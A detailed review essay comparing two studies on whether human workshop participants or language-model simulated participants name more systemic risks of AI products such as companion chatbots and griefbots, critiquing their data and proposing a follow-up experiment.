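| Heading on the sheet | From the workshops | From simulated stakeholders |
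|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | 6 | 10 |
| Human interaction | 8 | 6 |
| Systemic impact | 6 | 4 |

The workshop sheet includes the risks that users will feel harmed if the chatbot changes and that new companies will find it harder to establish themselves. The other sheet has more entries about the product's performance, such as missing signs of a crisis or failing under heavy use.

The difference in systemic risks is in the same direction as Govers and colleagues observed, but it is only two entries. It could easily come from the sampling, since Zhou and colleagues drew the entries at random from each source's top-ranked risks. It could also come from how the risks were categorized. The workshop sheet labels social alienation among heavy users who rely too much on the chatbot as systemic, but increased loneliness or disconnection from humans as human interaction. Recategorizing one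 or two such entries would remove the difference. The sheet also labels unclear accountability and difficulties in legislating as systemic, so the count depends heavily on where a coder puts legal risks.

The workshop sheet probably also includes risks that people named with help from AI. Zhou and colleagues describe its source as 45 practitioners in eight workshops who started with no risks in front of them. But only 26 people, in five workshops, worked on the chatbot without an AI tool. If all 45 came from the workshops of Govers and colleagues, at least 19 of them had an AI tool available, and the full set of 244 "practitioner" risks would be a mix of human and AI-assisted answers.

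### Who took part

Everyone in the 15 workshops had at least a bachelor's degree, and the average age was 31. Researchers made up 43% of the participants, people from the private sector 37% and students 20%. Each team included at least two people with a background in computer science. Govers and colleagues wanted people like those who would help design an AI product, and they acknowledge that other groups might respond differently. People who volunteer for a workshop on the impacts of AI have probably read more than most about its possible effects on society, which could make their lists more systemic than those of ordinary chatbot users.

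Govers and colleagues recruited strangers individually through mailing lists and posters. The sessions therefore involved no existing friendships or rivalries, and no manager whose ideas participants might hesitate to criticise. The researchers name existing leadership and power dynamics as a subject for future work.

The lack of medical expertise is a particular problem for the kidney system. None of the 14 people in its AI-assisted teams came from health or the life sciences, and the researchers had screened the raters for work in law or AI engineering, not medicine. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has and therefore helps less with specialised products. That may be true, but testing it would require a team with transplant doctors or nurses.

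The evaluation had only five human-only teams. This is the most serious limitation for comparing human and AI risks, though the paper does not list it. One person can change the character of a whole board. In one workshop, a policy worker recommended "FDA-like approvals" for chatbots, meaning that a regulator would have to approve them, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. With so few teams, two or three participants who think like that could make people's risks look considerably more systemic.

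## A Futures Wheel study in which AI agents named the more systemic risks

Unlike Govers and colleagues, Fröhling and colleagues set out to compare the risks people listed with those a model listed, and they measured the difference. They focused on harms that impact assessments tend to neglect because the harms lie years ahead. A technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about what it will do. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The researchers wanted to know whether simulated participants could help by listing systemic risks before a product is in wide use.

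The researchers picked four products at different levels of technology readiness, on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven in everyday use). The companion chatbot is at 9, a soft toy that answers children's science questions is at 7, and the griefbot is at 5. The app for arranging assisted dying is at 2 because it exists only as a concept. Earlier methodological advice was to avoid anything below 4, since people struggle to imagine the effects of something so speculative. The researchers included the app to see whether a model would do better.

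The researchers concluded that the simulated participants named more systemic risks than people did, and the ratings support this for three of the four products. Some of the paper's other comparisons are less reliable because its main text and appendices are inconsistent.

### Filling in the wheel

The simulated participants went through the wheel's usual three rounds, but the third instruction asked for "systemic consequences" and one significant impact of each. Its definition of the term was adapted from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three instructions required participants to state outcomes as present certainties instead of possibilities, which is why one entry reads "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally" and not that trust might fall.

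In a pilot without the six attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round results were risks, so the researchers added the attitudes to get a more balanced range. With them, an average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, including 32 risks, and 110 for the griefbot, including 58 risks. The pessimistic participants produced mostly risks, while the optimistic ones contributed more of the benefits. The researchers also tried a fourth round but dropped it because the chains had reached systemic consequences by the third.

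The AI agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each run took under two minutes and cost roughly seven US cents. GPT-5 would have cost about 75 times as much. In trial runs, GPT-5 and an open model from Meta produced much the same mix of consequences as the small model, with most of them social and hardly any environmental.

The 30 runs per product showed how stable the procedure was, but the experts rated only 110 risks in all, between 25 and 32 per product. That is about as many as one run produces for the toy, and fewer than one run produces for the griefbot. So the ratings don't compare 30 runs of a model with one group of people.

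### The people who wrote lists and the people who rated them

For each product, six laypeople and six experts filled in a wheel without AI help. For the toy, the griefbot and the app, another six laypeople and six experts did so with AI help, for a total of 42 laypeople and 42 experts. Each human list therefore combines the work of six people, just as each run combines the work of six simulated participants.

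The researchers used Prolific to recruit participants, all in the United States, and matched the experts to the products. Software engineers, product developers and interface designers worked on the chatbot, school staff on the toy, psychologists on the griefbot, and doctors and nurses on the app. All six laypeople who worked on the chatbot were 35 or older, so their list may miss what teenagers or students would worry about.

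Everyone worked alone, so unlike the teams in Govers and colleagues' workshops, they couldn't build on one another's ideas. Each person's screen showed a description of the product and the wheel. People in the AI-assisted group also had a chat window for exploring what they might have missed and a button that generated consequences for them.

The 170 experts who rated the simulated participants' risks gave 2,331 ratings, or about 21 per risk. The other 120 experts gave 1,030 ratings of 89 human risks, or about 12 per risk. They were managers, designers, developers, lawyers and healthcare professionals who used AI at work and knew something about risk assessment. The appendix tables that sort the risks by subject show 243 human risks for the toy, the griefbot and the app, so either the experts rated only 89 of them, little more than a third, or one of the counts is wrong.

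Before the rating began, the researchers showed each rater a risk they had classed as systemic and kept only the raters who agreed. This removed people who misread the definition, but also people who use the word "systemic" more strictly than the researchers do. Both groups of raters took the same test, so it probably raised the systemic share of every list and did not create the gap between the lists.

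The seven specialists, whom the paper calls domain leaders, each gave an interview of 45 to 90 minutes. They read about a product, discarded risks that seemed unclear or not systemic, placed the rest on a grid of likelihood and impact, and named missing risks. Two assessed the toy, three the griefbot and two the app. They had relevant knowledge, for example of mourning practices or palliative care, but four were doctoral candidates, so "leader" doesn't imply seniority. The researchers found the first two through a mailing list at their own organisation, and those two recommended the others.

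### How long the lists were

The main text's ranges for the length of the human lists don't fully match the appendix. The counts below come from the appendix tables that sort each list by subject.

| Who wrote the list | Chatbot | Toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 25 | 27 | 32 | 26 |
| Laypeople alone | 14 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Experts alone | 30 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
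| Laypeople with AI help | – | 13 | 33 | 23 |
| Experts with AI help | – | 23 | 33 | 32 |

People without AI help produced fewer risks than the simulated participants in seven of the eight cases. The exception is the chatbot, for which six people who build software listed 30 risks and the model listed 25. The main text presents the pattern as general and gives the experts' range as 7 to 17, which leaves out the chatbot.

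The chatbot experts may have done well because they knew this kind of product from their work. The doctors and nurses, who named seven risks, had to imagine an app that nobody has built. But each group had only six people, so one talkative chatbot expert could account for much of the difference.

Experts who had AI help listed two to four and a half times as many risks as experts who worked alone. For laypeople, AI help made almost no difference on the toy (13 risks against 14) or the app (23 against 20), but on the griefbot their list grew from 18 to 33. The people who had AI help were not the same people who worked alone, so some of the changes may come from who happened to take part.

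### How many of the risks were systemic

When the researchers combined the raters' votes on each risk, 84% of the simulated participants' risks for the chatbot counted as systemic, as did 100% for the toy, 97% for the griefbot and 92% for the app. The share was lowest for the chatbot, the only one of the four that millions of people already use, so it did not fall steadily as the products became more speculative.

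The specialists accepted a smaller share of the risks, about 75% according to the main text, and the figures for the seven individuals range from 53% to 92%. The two who worked on the app accepted 58% and 92%. Each specialist then rated between a third and four-fifths of the risks they had accepted as both likely and serious.

By the combined votes, the shares for people working alone were much lower, from 12% (two of the psychologists' 17 griefbot risks) to 43%, except for the doctors and nurses' short list for the app. With AI help, the shares ranged from 43% to 63%.

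These human percentages are hard to check. For the app, the published list shows 11 risks from experts working alone, but the appendix gives only seven. The main text also quotes "The app could be misused against unwilling individuals" as typical of laypeople, but in the published list it is listed as an expert's. The researchers seem to have mixed up some of the laypeople's and experts' entries.

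Averaging the individual ratings avoids this problem because it pools laypeople and experts. It also avoids the widening effect of majority votes. This table gives the share of ratings in which an expert called a risk systemic.

| Who wrote the risks | Toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 86% | 78% | 78% |
| People alone | 68% | 52% | 63% |
| People with AI help | 54% | 66% | 63% |

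For all three products, the simulated participants' risks were rated "systemic" more often than those of people working alone, by 15 to 26 percentage points. This difference is clear but much smaller than 97% against 12%, and more than half of the ratings of people's unaided risks were also "systemic". The confidence intervals all exclude zero, though they would be wider if they accounted for each rater scoring many risks.

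AI help did not reliably make people's risks more systemic. The share of systemic risks rose for the griefbot, stayed the same for the app and fell for the toy. If people had just copied the model's suggestions, their lists should have become more like the model's. Most of the risks AI-assisted participants listed for the toy concerned individual children, such as "Written grammar suffers as a result", so participants may have asked the model for more of what they already had in mind.

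The table has no column for the chatbot, the only product that Fröhling and colleagues share with Govers and colleagues. Twelve people listed its risks without AI help, and the appendix sorts those risks by subject, but the paper doesn't report what share of them were systemic or compare ratings. None of the specialists worked on the chatbot either, although the main text gives a figure of 72% for it among their ratings. The claim that a model's risks are more systemic than people's is therefore based only on the toy, the griefbot and the app.

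The study also measured the reach of harms but not when they would appear. The specialists judged how likely each harm was in the near future. An entry such as "Future generations exhibit reduced social competencies" is clearly about the long term, but most entries have no date. The researchers recommend adding other methods, such as scenarios and long-term studies, to work out how a harm might develop over 5 to 25 years.

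### Likelihood, severity and novelty

Raters also scored each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and rated their agreement with ten statements about it on the same scale. Each cell below shows the average for the simulated participants, then the average for people working alone.

| Rating | Toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
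| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Plausible result of the product | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Found only in this product | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| Novel ("I have not heard about it before") | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Original or surprising | 3.20 / 3.35 | 3.26 / 2.71 | 3.21 / 3.03 |
| Takes a lot of learning to engage with | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |
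| Useful for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |

According to the main text, the risks people named scored between 1 and 2.3 on novelty and originality for most products, and raters found them more likely and more severe than the model's. The scores in the appendix don't match this. People's average novelty scores were close to 3, slightly above the model's for two of the three products. The model's risks scored higher on severity for all three, and likelihood was about equal except for the griefbot, where the model's risks scored much higher. The abstract's narrower claim, that experts' risks seemed more likely, could still be true because the appendix averages combine experts with laypeople.

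The largest consistent difference was that raters thought they would have to learn considerably more before they could act on the model's risks than on people's. People's risks were also more specific to the product, clearly so for the toy and the app. A team that has to fix something next month would probably find the human list more useful.

For the griefbot, the raters preferred the model's risks on almost every measure, including plausibility and usefulness for policy. The researchers suggest that people struggle more with distant, uncertain products. But the app is more speculative than the griefbot, and people's risks for the app scored higher than the model's on plausibility and almost as high on usefulness. The pattern may have more to do with which people worked on the griefbot.

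None of the lists scored high on novelty. The model scored lowest for the chatbot (2.64), as expected for a product whose dangers have been in the news for years. The set-up may also have limited the model's novelty, because its six simulated participants differed only in a word or two about their attitude and never exchanged ideas. Zhou and colleagues later gave simulated participants different roles, such as developer or regulator, and let them pass ideas through a network. Novelty was about half a point higher, out of five, than with multi-agent methods that did not use their network.

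### What each group wrote about

The simulated participants wrote in a bureaucratic style. Their griefbot list includes rising compliance costs, "market volatility and investor wariness", and courts around the world overloaded by lawsuits about AI avatars. Laypeople wrote more bluntly and focused more on everyday life, with entries such as "People could lose their jobs". The specialists often wrote about culture and practice, such as people talking less about death once they had a griefbot to turn to.

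Sometimes people and the model described much the same harm at different scales. A layperson's entry about chatbots mentioned failing support networks, while the model wrote "Traditional social support networks weaken globally". In other cases, people supplied detail that the model left out. The model wrote of "regulatory fragmentation", and people wrote that one country might treat an AI toy as an ordinary consumer product while another applies its child-protection rules.

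The contrast between institutional and personal risks has exceptions. The published list for the app attributes nine risks to laypeople, and nearly all concern the company, its lawyers or the providers. One of them, "The company dissolves due to lack of users", is neither a personal threat nor a harm to society. The experts' risks for the same app include "Corporations gain monopolies on assisted suicide" and "Emotional detachment from suicide across society", which are as systemic as anything the model wrote.

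The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model sort every risk into one of six subjects. The table shows the totals of their counts, and the last column excludes the chatbot.

| Subject | Simulated participants | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 62 (56%) | 94 (72%) | 111 (71%) |
| Legal | 25 (23%) | 15 (12%) | 24 (15%) |
| Technological | 9 (8%) | 6 (5%) | 7 (4%) |
| Economic | 7 (6%) | 13 (10%) | 13 (8%) |
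| Political | 7 (6%) | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Environmental | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 130 | 157 |

People working alone listed two political and 13 economic risks, although the main text describes both subjects as entirely absent from their answers. Economic risks made up a larger share of their lists than of the model's. Legal and political risks were more prominent in the model's lists, and five of its seven political risks concerned the app. The model's lists were also spread more evenly over the six subjects in most cases, but for the toy the laypeople's list was more even (0.50 against 0.42 on the Shannon index).

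Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the subjects overlap. The instructions to o3 put the government's impact on health under political, health consciousness under social, and health and safety law under legal. An overwhelmed hospital system could go under any of the three. One researcher hand-sorted 25 of the risks written by the chatbot and mostly agreed with o3. The check included no risks written by people, so it can't show whether o3 sorted their plainer wording equally well.

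That caution does not apply to the empty environmental row. Only the two specialists on the toy raised an environmental harm, electronic waste, when the researchers interviewed them. Fröhling and colleagues suspect that the instructions and the training data both contributed to the model's omission. They suggest asking for each subject by name or adding a simulated participant to look for environmental harm.

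Technical risks were nearly as rare. None of the 21 published chatbot risks describes the chatbot giving somebody a bad answer, such as telling a suicidal user that nobody would miss them. The closest are about leaked data and cybersecurity. The researchers also didn't tell the model how capable the AI in each product would be, and they acknowledge that the same app could pose quite different risks if it used a stronger AI.

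They also worry about the bureaucratic tone. If assessors get used to lists full of compliance costs and market confidence, they may look for regulatory fixes and pay less attention to what happens to a grieving family.

### What the specialists threw out and what they added

The specialists gave five kinds of reasons for rejecting the model's risks:

- The risk was too general. One specialist dismissed data breaches because "it's anything with AI".
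- The product would not plausibly cause it. Another doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion".
- The wording was too vague. "Changes in family values" could mean almost anything.
- The harm stayed with individuals. A specialist on the toy expected a counter-movement if children's social skills declined, and so did not count the decline as systemic.
- The change looked more like a benefit, as with the growth of international health services.

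The last of these may come from the sorting step. Each simulated participant kept its attitude while labelling the consequences it had generated, so an alarmed participant could easily mark a neutral change as a risk. The griefbot list includes the entry "Specialized mental health services expand internationally", which many people would call good news.

Doubts about whether the product would cause the listed risks are more serious, because they affect the share of risks rated systemic. Each extra step in the wheel moves an entry further from the product, and a phrase such as "widespread social unrest and instability" sounds systemic whatever the product is. A rater can reasonably tick "systemic" for it without believing that a chatbot would cause it. The survey asked about plausibility separately, and the risks people listed unaided scored higher on that question for the toy and the app.

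Even so, the specialists found the model's lists broad and useful. One said, "There were a few risks that I never thought about in this way". Several liked not having to start from an empty page.

The 19 risks they added are mostly more concrete than the model's. For the toy, they included children mourning a discontinued companion, and a backlash in some cultures against girls who become keen on science. For the griefbot, they included blackmail using data about a death, and software taking over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities traditionally handle. For the app, one specialist feared that providers might steer women towards assisted dying where they have little access to healthcare.

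At least one of the 19 additions was already on the model's lists. A specialist warned that local governments could use the app to put pressure on vulnerable groups, and the model had already written "Vulnerable populations face systemic coercion pressures". The specialist also named who would apply the pressure, so a regulator would know whom to look at first. Another addition, that policy debates overlook how people actually experience dying, is closer to a criticism of the whole exercise than to a risk of the app.

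The specialists had also just spent part of an hour reading risks written by other people and by the model when the researchers asked them what was missing, so their additions show what knowledgeable people can add to an existing list. The researchers didn't ask them to fill in their own wheel, so the study can't show how systemic their risks would have been without that list.

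## Why the two studies disagree

Govers et al. and Fröhling et al. may both be right. Both studies compared people with a language model, but gave the model very different tasks. The workshop assistant had to write short notes about problems a developer could act on, while the simulated participants had to write about damage to markets and whole societies. If the risks people list fall between these two in scope, they will look systemic next to the assistant's notes and narrow next to the simulated participants' lists.

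The instructions are only one of many differences, though, so the others need checking too.

| | Workshop study | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| People worked | In teams of four to seven | Alone |
| People's task | Risks that a developer team could address | Three rounds of consequences |
| Model's task | One risk per request, in under ten words | Three rounds, ending in "systemic consequences" |
| When the model wrote | During the session, with the team's notes as input | Separately from the people |
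| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Products compared | Chatbot, kidney system | Toy, griefbot, assisted-dying app |
| Who judged "systemic" | The researchers, without a stated definition | 290 outside raters, with a definition on every card |
| More systemic | People (no count) | The model, by 15 to 26 percentage points |

### What the researchers asked the models for

When a workshop team pressed the button for a new risk, the software prompted GPT-4.1 to "Generate 1 specific, actionable AI risk for this use case". The answer had to start with a verb, as in "Amplifies discrimination in hiring decisions", an example from the prompt, and the reader naturally takes the AI system as the subject. The word "actionable" also favours risks that come from the system itself, since a developer can fix a program that misreads CVs but can do little about a shrinking public health service.

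In the third round of the agent study, the researchers asked for "multiple systemic consequences for each path". They counted a consequence as systemic if it had a significant impact on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The model seems to have applied this definition literally. Eight of its 21 published chatbot risks contain "globally", "worldwide" or a form of "international", compared with none of the 14 from people.

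The ten-word limit probably mattered less than it seems, because a systemic risk can fit within it. "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", from the agent study, is five words long. The fixed list of categories didn't rule out systemic risks either, because one of the six was "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". The prompt required the model to tag each new risk with its category, so Govers and colleagues could have counted how many it placed in that category, but they don't report a count.

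Another button in their tool let teams get the AI's opinion, and its prompt listed suggested topics, beginning with "data/model characteristics, governance requirements, policy considerations". This may explain why the researchers found that the assistant's risks were mostly about legal matters or the model's capabilities. But the same prompt later listed "systemic influences", and the paper doesn't report how often teams pressed each button.

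Another button gave hints of three to five words about gaps on the board. Its prompt suggested topics such as social inequality, economic displacement and environmental impacts. If a team wrote its own note from a hint, the note would presumably count as human. Some of the systemic risks credited to people in the AI-assisted teams may therefore have started with the model.

### One risk written three ways

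Suppose a chatbot companion keeps suicidal users talking and never mentions a crisis line. Here are three invented ways to put that on a risk list:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Fails to refer suicidal users to a crisis line |
| Interaction | Suicidal users confide in the chatbot and never call a crisis line |
| Systemic | Crisis lines lose touch with suicidal people, leading to more deaths nationwide |

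All three could describe the same events, but someone who sorts entries by their grammatical subject would put them in three different categories. The first starts with a verb and has nine words, which fits the workshop assistant's format. The last fits the agent study's template, which joined a consequence to its impact with "leading to".

Phrasing can't explain everything, because the systemic entry adds a claim about the whole country, and a developer who reads only the capability entry may never think about what happens to crisis lines. Researchers could separate the wording from the thought behind it by asking the writer of each entry who would be harmed and how many people that might be, but neither study did this.

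A model's output is also sensitive to small changes in its instructions. When Fröhling and colleagues added a word or two to give each simulated participant an attitude, an almost entirely negative list became a mixed one. However, this result concerns the balance of positive and negative items, not how far a harm reaches.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) comes closer to testing which harms an instruction brings out. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. For one small open model from the Mistral family, attempts to elicit psychological harm succeeded 23% of the time when the instructions contained no definitions of harm and 15% when they did. The figures were 16% and 17% for physical harm, and 21% and 18% for harm to people's autonomy. The standard errors are around three percentage points, so only the difference for psychological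 harm is likely to be more than noise, and even that is uncertain because three comparisons were made. The experiment also measured whether attacks worked rather than which risks come to mind.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) also supports the view that a prompt's framing steers a model's answers, though the effect differs between models and tasks. None of this evidence comes from a test that changes only the instruction and then counts the capability, interaction and systemic risks in the answers. Even so, when researchers ask a model for systemic consequences, the request itself explains most of why the model lists them.

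### What the people knew about the task

The instructions explain the disagreement best if people and models were given different ones. In the workshops, both had to be specific and practical. Govers and colleagues report that people still wrote the more systemic risks, so a narrow instruction seems to have limited them less than it limited the model.

Teams using the Futures Wheel had more freedom, however. They could include harms only loosely tied to the product, as long as a company, a government official or the users themselves could do something about them. Across all 15 workshops, 145 of the 344 risks (42%) came from the wheel. The assistant's prompt for a new risk named the brainstorming method but included none of these permissions.

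The studies also had different starting points. A wheel team began with chatbot companions becoming mainstream, which is already a change in society. For a new risk, the assistant began with a description of one product. Large-scale harms are easier to think of when the starting point already involves millions of users.

It is harder to tell what people knew in the agent study. Fröhling and colleagues say the on-screen wheel mirrored the model's procedure, with pop-up prompts for each round, but their text doesn't quote the prompts. If people saw the definition of "systemic", they had nearly the same task as the model, and the gap between them needs another explanation. If they saw only "what happens next?", the researchers compared a model that was given the goal with people who were not.

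The entries fit the second possibility better. "Become more withdrawn" and "Family relationship problems" would be odd answers to a request for harms to international markets or society as a whole. But participants in online studies sometimes skim instructions, so these participants may have seen the definition and ignored it.

Another difficulty is that every rating card carried the same definition that the model had received in its prompt. The model could therefore write to the raters' criteria, and its entries are full of references to markets and public health and the phrase "at scale". Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may have narrowed the raters' perspective, which would affect both lists. The greater concern is that it favoured whichever list had been written to match it.

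### Who went first, and how many rounds there were

Workshop teams mostly turned to the assistant when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. One participant said nobody on the team wanted its help before they had thought of some ideas themselves. By then the board probably held the obvious social harms. The model had to avoid repeating those, so it may have listed faults in the product because they were what was left.

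This explanation is almost as convincing as the one based on the instructions, and both could contribute to the disagreement. The researchers could check it if they have kept a record of the order in which notes appeared on the boards. If the assistant's earliest risks were as narrow as its last ones, timing would matter little. The simulated participants had no such constraint, because each one started with an empty wheel.

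The number of rounds may also explain the disagreement. A request for a single risk produces only the first thing that goes wrong, while three rounds, each building on the last, can lead from a lonely user to an overloaded health service. The workshop assistant had a button for building on an existing note, but teams had to choose to use it.

Rounds alone are unlikely to be enough, though. The people in the agent study also went through three, and their unaided risks still received far fewer "systemic" ratings than the model's. The published results can't separate the two causes for the model, because the researchers introduced the definition in the same round as the third link in the chain. In the first round, they told the model simply to "list first order implications", without mentioning systemic effects. They have released their procedure, so someone could rerun it with that plain wording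 in all three rounds. If the risks stayed systemic, the chain would be the main cause.

### Teams, products and raters

Teams might name more systemic harms than individuals because members bring different knowledge. A policy worker can turn a colleague's remark about one lonely user into a point about regulation. But the Futures Wheel requires unanimity, which would tend to remove sweeping claims. Neither study had people do the same task both alone and in teams, so we can't tell whether teamwork increases or reduces the number of systemic harms named. Teamwork can't explain the gap within the agent study either, because the simulated participants also worked alone.

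The difference in products is a weak explanation for the disagreement. The chatbot is the only product both studies cover. Fröhling and colleagues don't report how systemic the risks people listed for it were, but their published lists give some indication. Of the 14 entries from people, only "Human support networks fail" plainly describes a harm to more than individual users and those around them. Two others are about the chatbot handling a crisis badly. All of the model's 21 entries concern populations, institutions, markets or society. These are only the published entries, and another reader might sort one or two differently, but the model's list is clearly more systemic, so the agent study's result would probably have held for the chatbot too.

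Differences between the two groups of raters also seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because both groups went through the same screening and the gap is large, at up to 26 percentage points. The more serious problem is that raters may have judged each risk against the others they had just seen, which could have made the gap larger or smaller.

The workshop study has no equivalent ratings because the researchers compared the lists by reading them. They might have called people's risks "more systemic" only because people wrote about relationships and habits while the assistant wrote about software. Many such risks would not meet the agent study's stricter definition. In that case, the two studies' results would differ partly because they use "systemic" differently.

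### Whether a newer model would change the result

The choice of model explains little of the disagreement. GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the highly systemic lists, is a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4.1, which wrote the narrow notes. The difference in size could affect the quality of the ideas, but there is no obvious reason it would turn a list about product faults into one about global instability.

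Both models date from 2025, however, and newer ones might behave differently. The best evidence is a trial in which Fröhling and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times on each of three models. GPT-5 listed more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but they were still mostly social, and almost none were environmental.

The published examples suggest a difference in detail. On the loss of social support, Meta's open model wrote that "Traditional support systems are being eroded", while GPT-5 wrote that informal networks "shrink as digital emotional anchors reduce demand for human helpers". GPT-5's version includes a cause, which makes it easier to judge whether the harm is plausible. But the researchers picked the examples, and a handful of sentences can't show how often GPT-5 included a cause.

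The trial also kept the instruction the same, so it shows that three models respond similarly to a request for systemic consequences, but not what any of them would list if the request were neutral. No one seems to have published a repeat of either study with a model from 2026. If newer models follow instructions more closely, they may well write even narrower notes for the workshop tool and even more sweeping ones for the wheel, which would widen the disagreement.

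Changing the set-up can change a model's list more than using a newer model does. In one alternative set-up, Zhou and colleagues gave simulated participants different jobs and let them exchange ideas.

### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest test would give some people and some runs of a model the narrow instruction, which asks for specific risks that a developer could fix, and give the others the systemic instruction with the full definition. All of them would get the same description of a companion chatbot, work alone, start from an empty page and list ten risks in a single round. Coders would then sort all the risks together, using written definitions of capability, interaction and systemic risk, without knowing which author or instruction produced each one.

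These invented results show how both studies could be right:

| Instruction | Systemic share, people | Systemic share, model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30% | 10% |
| Systemic | 55% | 90% |

Here people lead by 20 percentage points under the narrow instruction, and the model leads by 35 under the systemic one. Changing the instruction shifts people's lists by 25 points and the model's by 80. A crossover like this seems the most likely outcome, because the model in the agent study kept closely to its definition. Other outcomes would suggest different explanations.

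| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People lead under the narrow instruction, the model under the systemic one | Each study is right about its own set-up, and models follow the instruction more closely than people do |
| People and models match under each instruction, but both lists change with it | The disagreement came from the instructions, and the author matters little |
| The model leads under both | The agent study's result applies more widely, and the workshop result probably came from timing or from the way the researchers read the notes |
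| People lead under both | The workshop result applies more widely, and the agent study's result depended on the three rounds or on people not knowing the definition |
| The instruction changes neither list | The cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the rounds, the teams or the coding |

A third instruction, "list the risks of this product", would be worth adding because it would show which risks people and models name without being steered. The first two would show only how they respond when steered one way or the other.

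The experiment needn't be large. Suppose the systemic share varies from list to list with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 15 points between people and models, the researchers would need this many lists in each of the four groups:

n = 7.84 × 0.30² / 0.15² ≈ 32

The number 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Finding out whether the instruction moves models 15 points more than it moves people would take four times as many lists, or about 126 per group. Ten per group would be enough to detect a 55-point difference like the one in the invented results. The AI lists should come from several models.

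If the crossover appeared, a second experiment could restore the three rounds, and a third could have people work in teams. Changing everything at once would again make it hard to tell which difference explained the results.

It would help if an outside group ran these tests, because both papers come from the same research group at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge. The group worked with different partners on each paper, and neither paper cites the other, but their main prompts open with the same words, "You are a participant in a brainstorming exercise structured as a". This common origin makes the contrast between the prompts easier to see, but both results also reflect one group's habits in choosing products, writing prompts and deciding what counts as a risk.

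## What people's lists and models' lists leave out

Changing the instruction can change which risks appear on a list, but some risks are easy to miss under almost any instruction. Psychologists have studied for half a century why people overlook things that could go wrong. More recently, computer scientists have measured how similar different models' answers are. Most of this work used other tasks, such as judging why cars fail to start or writing metaphors, so it can suggest why a risk list has gaps but can't prove it. Research on AI risks mostly compares groups of people, namely developers, researchers and the general public.

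### Missing branches on a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

In one experiment, college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group's tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six named branches. Every student estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Students who noticed the gaps should have given "all other problems" a much larger share, because it now covered the causes from the missing branches.

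*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. The last column below, calculated from its figures, shows what percentage of the missing branches' share people moved to "all other problems". Someone who noticed every omission would have moved 100%.

| Who saw the tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Share people gave it | Part moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
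| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

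The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough. An expert reviewer should therefore catch more of a list's gaps than a layperson, but not all of them.

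Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included what mattered. If trust is the reason, gaps will be harder to notice in a polished risk list than in a messy one. If people are unsure about the branches, some of them haven't overlooked anything, such as a student who thinks of a dead ignition but files it under "battery".

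The task also differs from a real review because the students only had to estimate percentages. People who are asked directly what is missing may do better. For example, the seven specialists in the Futures Wheel study added 19 risks.

### Risks that come to mind easily

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability*. It usually works because common events are easier to remember, but a recent disaster or a frightening film can distort the judgment.

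Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of a civic organisation estimated the yearly US death toll from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers had a similar bias, running about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. When the researchers held the true death toll constant, participants gave higher estimates for causes with more coverage. The newspapers may have shaped people's fears or responded to fears their readers already had.

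A team listing the risks of a companion chatbot will probably think of a widely reported suicide before a slow decline in counselling budgets. This is an inference from the experiments, in which people rated causes of death that the researchers had already named. Listing depends on memory even more than rating does, so the bias could well be stronger when people write lists.

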